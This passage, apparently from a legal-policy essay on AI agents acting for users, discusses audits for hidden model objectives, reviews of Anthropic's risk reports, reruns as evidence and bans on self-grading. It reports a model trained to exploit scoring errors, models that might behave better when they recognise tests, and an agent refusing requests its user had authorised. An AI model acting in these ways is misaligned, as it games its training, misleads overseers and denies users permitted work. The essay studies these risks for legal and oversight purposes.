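Auditors can investigate a model's aims without relying on what it writes about itself. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores answers during training. They asked four teams, who did not know the model's aim, to investigate. Three teams found it by studying the training data, testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

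A user and her lawyer would normally have only as much access as the fourth team, so a court would have to order the provider to give an expert more access. The experiment also had a known answer, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the audit missed one.

Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that the models in its *Risk Report* have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. Its experience with deliberately adversarial training alone supports only "somewhat unlikely", so it also relies on its experience with earlier models, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their behaviour.

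METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that Claude Opus 4 could in theory engage in "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not be obvious in the company's tests. METR's (2026) review of the Claude Opus 4.6 assessment added that the tests might be less reliable if the model recognised them as tests. The tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

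In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

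Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They were also assessing the risk of catastrophe, not whether an agent sells houses too early. Still, if specialists with confidential information cannot confidently rule out misalignment, a judge in an ordinary dispute is unlikely to do better. This is the best evidence that Lord Eldon's problem has a counterpart in AI.

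The terms of the review also contained a conflict, because Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A legislature could ban such vetoes without knowing the companies' motives. That ban would meet the conditions of the human rule much better than a ban aimed at Claude, because the veto is written into an agreement and the company has money and a reputation to lose.

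### Rerunning the decision

An auditor can test for other suspected influences in the same way as for commissions, by rerunning the AI agent without the influence and comparing the results. If reruns are cheap and accurate, they strengthen the case for judging an agent's deals on their merits instead of banning them.

A language model can respond differently each time to the same prompt, so the results need careful interpretation. Suppose the provider had instructed the grandson's agent to favour quick sales, and the agent accepts the spring offer in 70 of 100 reruns with the instruction and 40 of 100 without it. The auditor has good evidence that the instruction matters. But if the instruction never leads the agent to reject an offer it would otherwise accept, it caused only 30 of the 70 sales, or 43%.

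A grandson who had to prove that the instruction probably changed the outcome of his own sale would therefore lose. Under a strict rule, he would have to prove only that the agent had acted under the conflicting instruction. Reruns provide better evidence of how an agent behaves, but a court cannot always use them to determine what happened in one case, so there is still some reason for a ban even when the auditor can identify and remove the influence.

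An aim acquired in training is harder to test, because the auditor can't delete it from the prompt. The auditor could try another model, but that model would differ in many other ways. A model that recognised the rerun as a test might also behave better than it did with a real customer.

Greenwood's contract tests assess an agent's conduct, not its aims. GPT-4o mini passed the final assessment in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and in all seven business ones. One notable failure was refusing requests that the user had authorised, which a trustee anxious about liability might also do. But another language model, or the same one, judged the answers, and Greenwood had not yet measured how much the verdicts varied between runs. Such tests can show that an agent usually behaves well in the situations tested.

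While hidden aims remain hard to rule out, a ban on self-grading is the easiest of the three to justify. It would give someone else a chance to notice a poor price before the grandson signed, though an aim could still affect the sale. A ban on acting for both sides would protect him from an agent that favoured the buyer, but not from one that favoured finishing quickly. A ban on holding assets would not help with that aim either, because the agent would have sold early whether or not it could hold assets.
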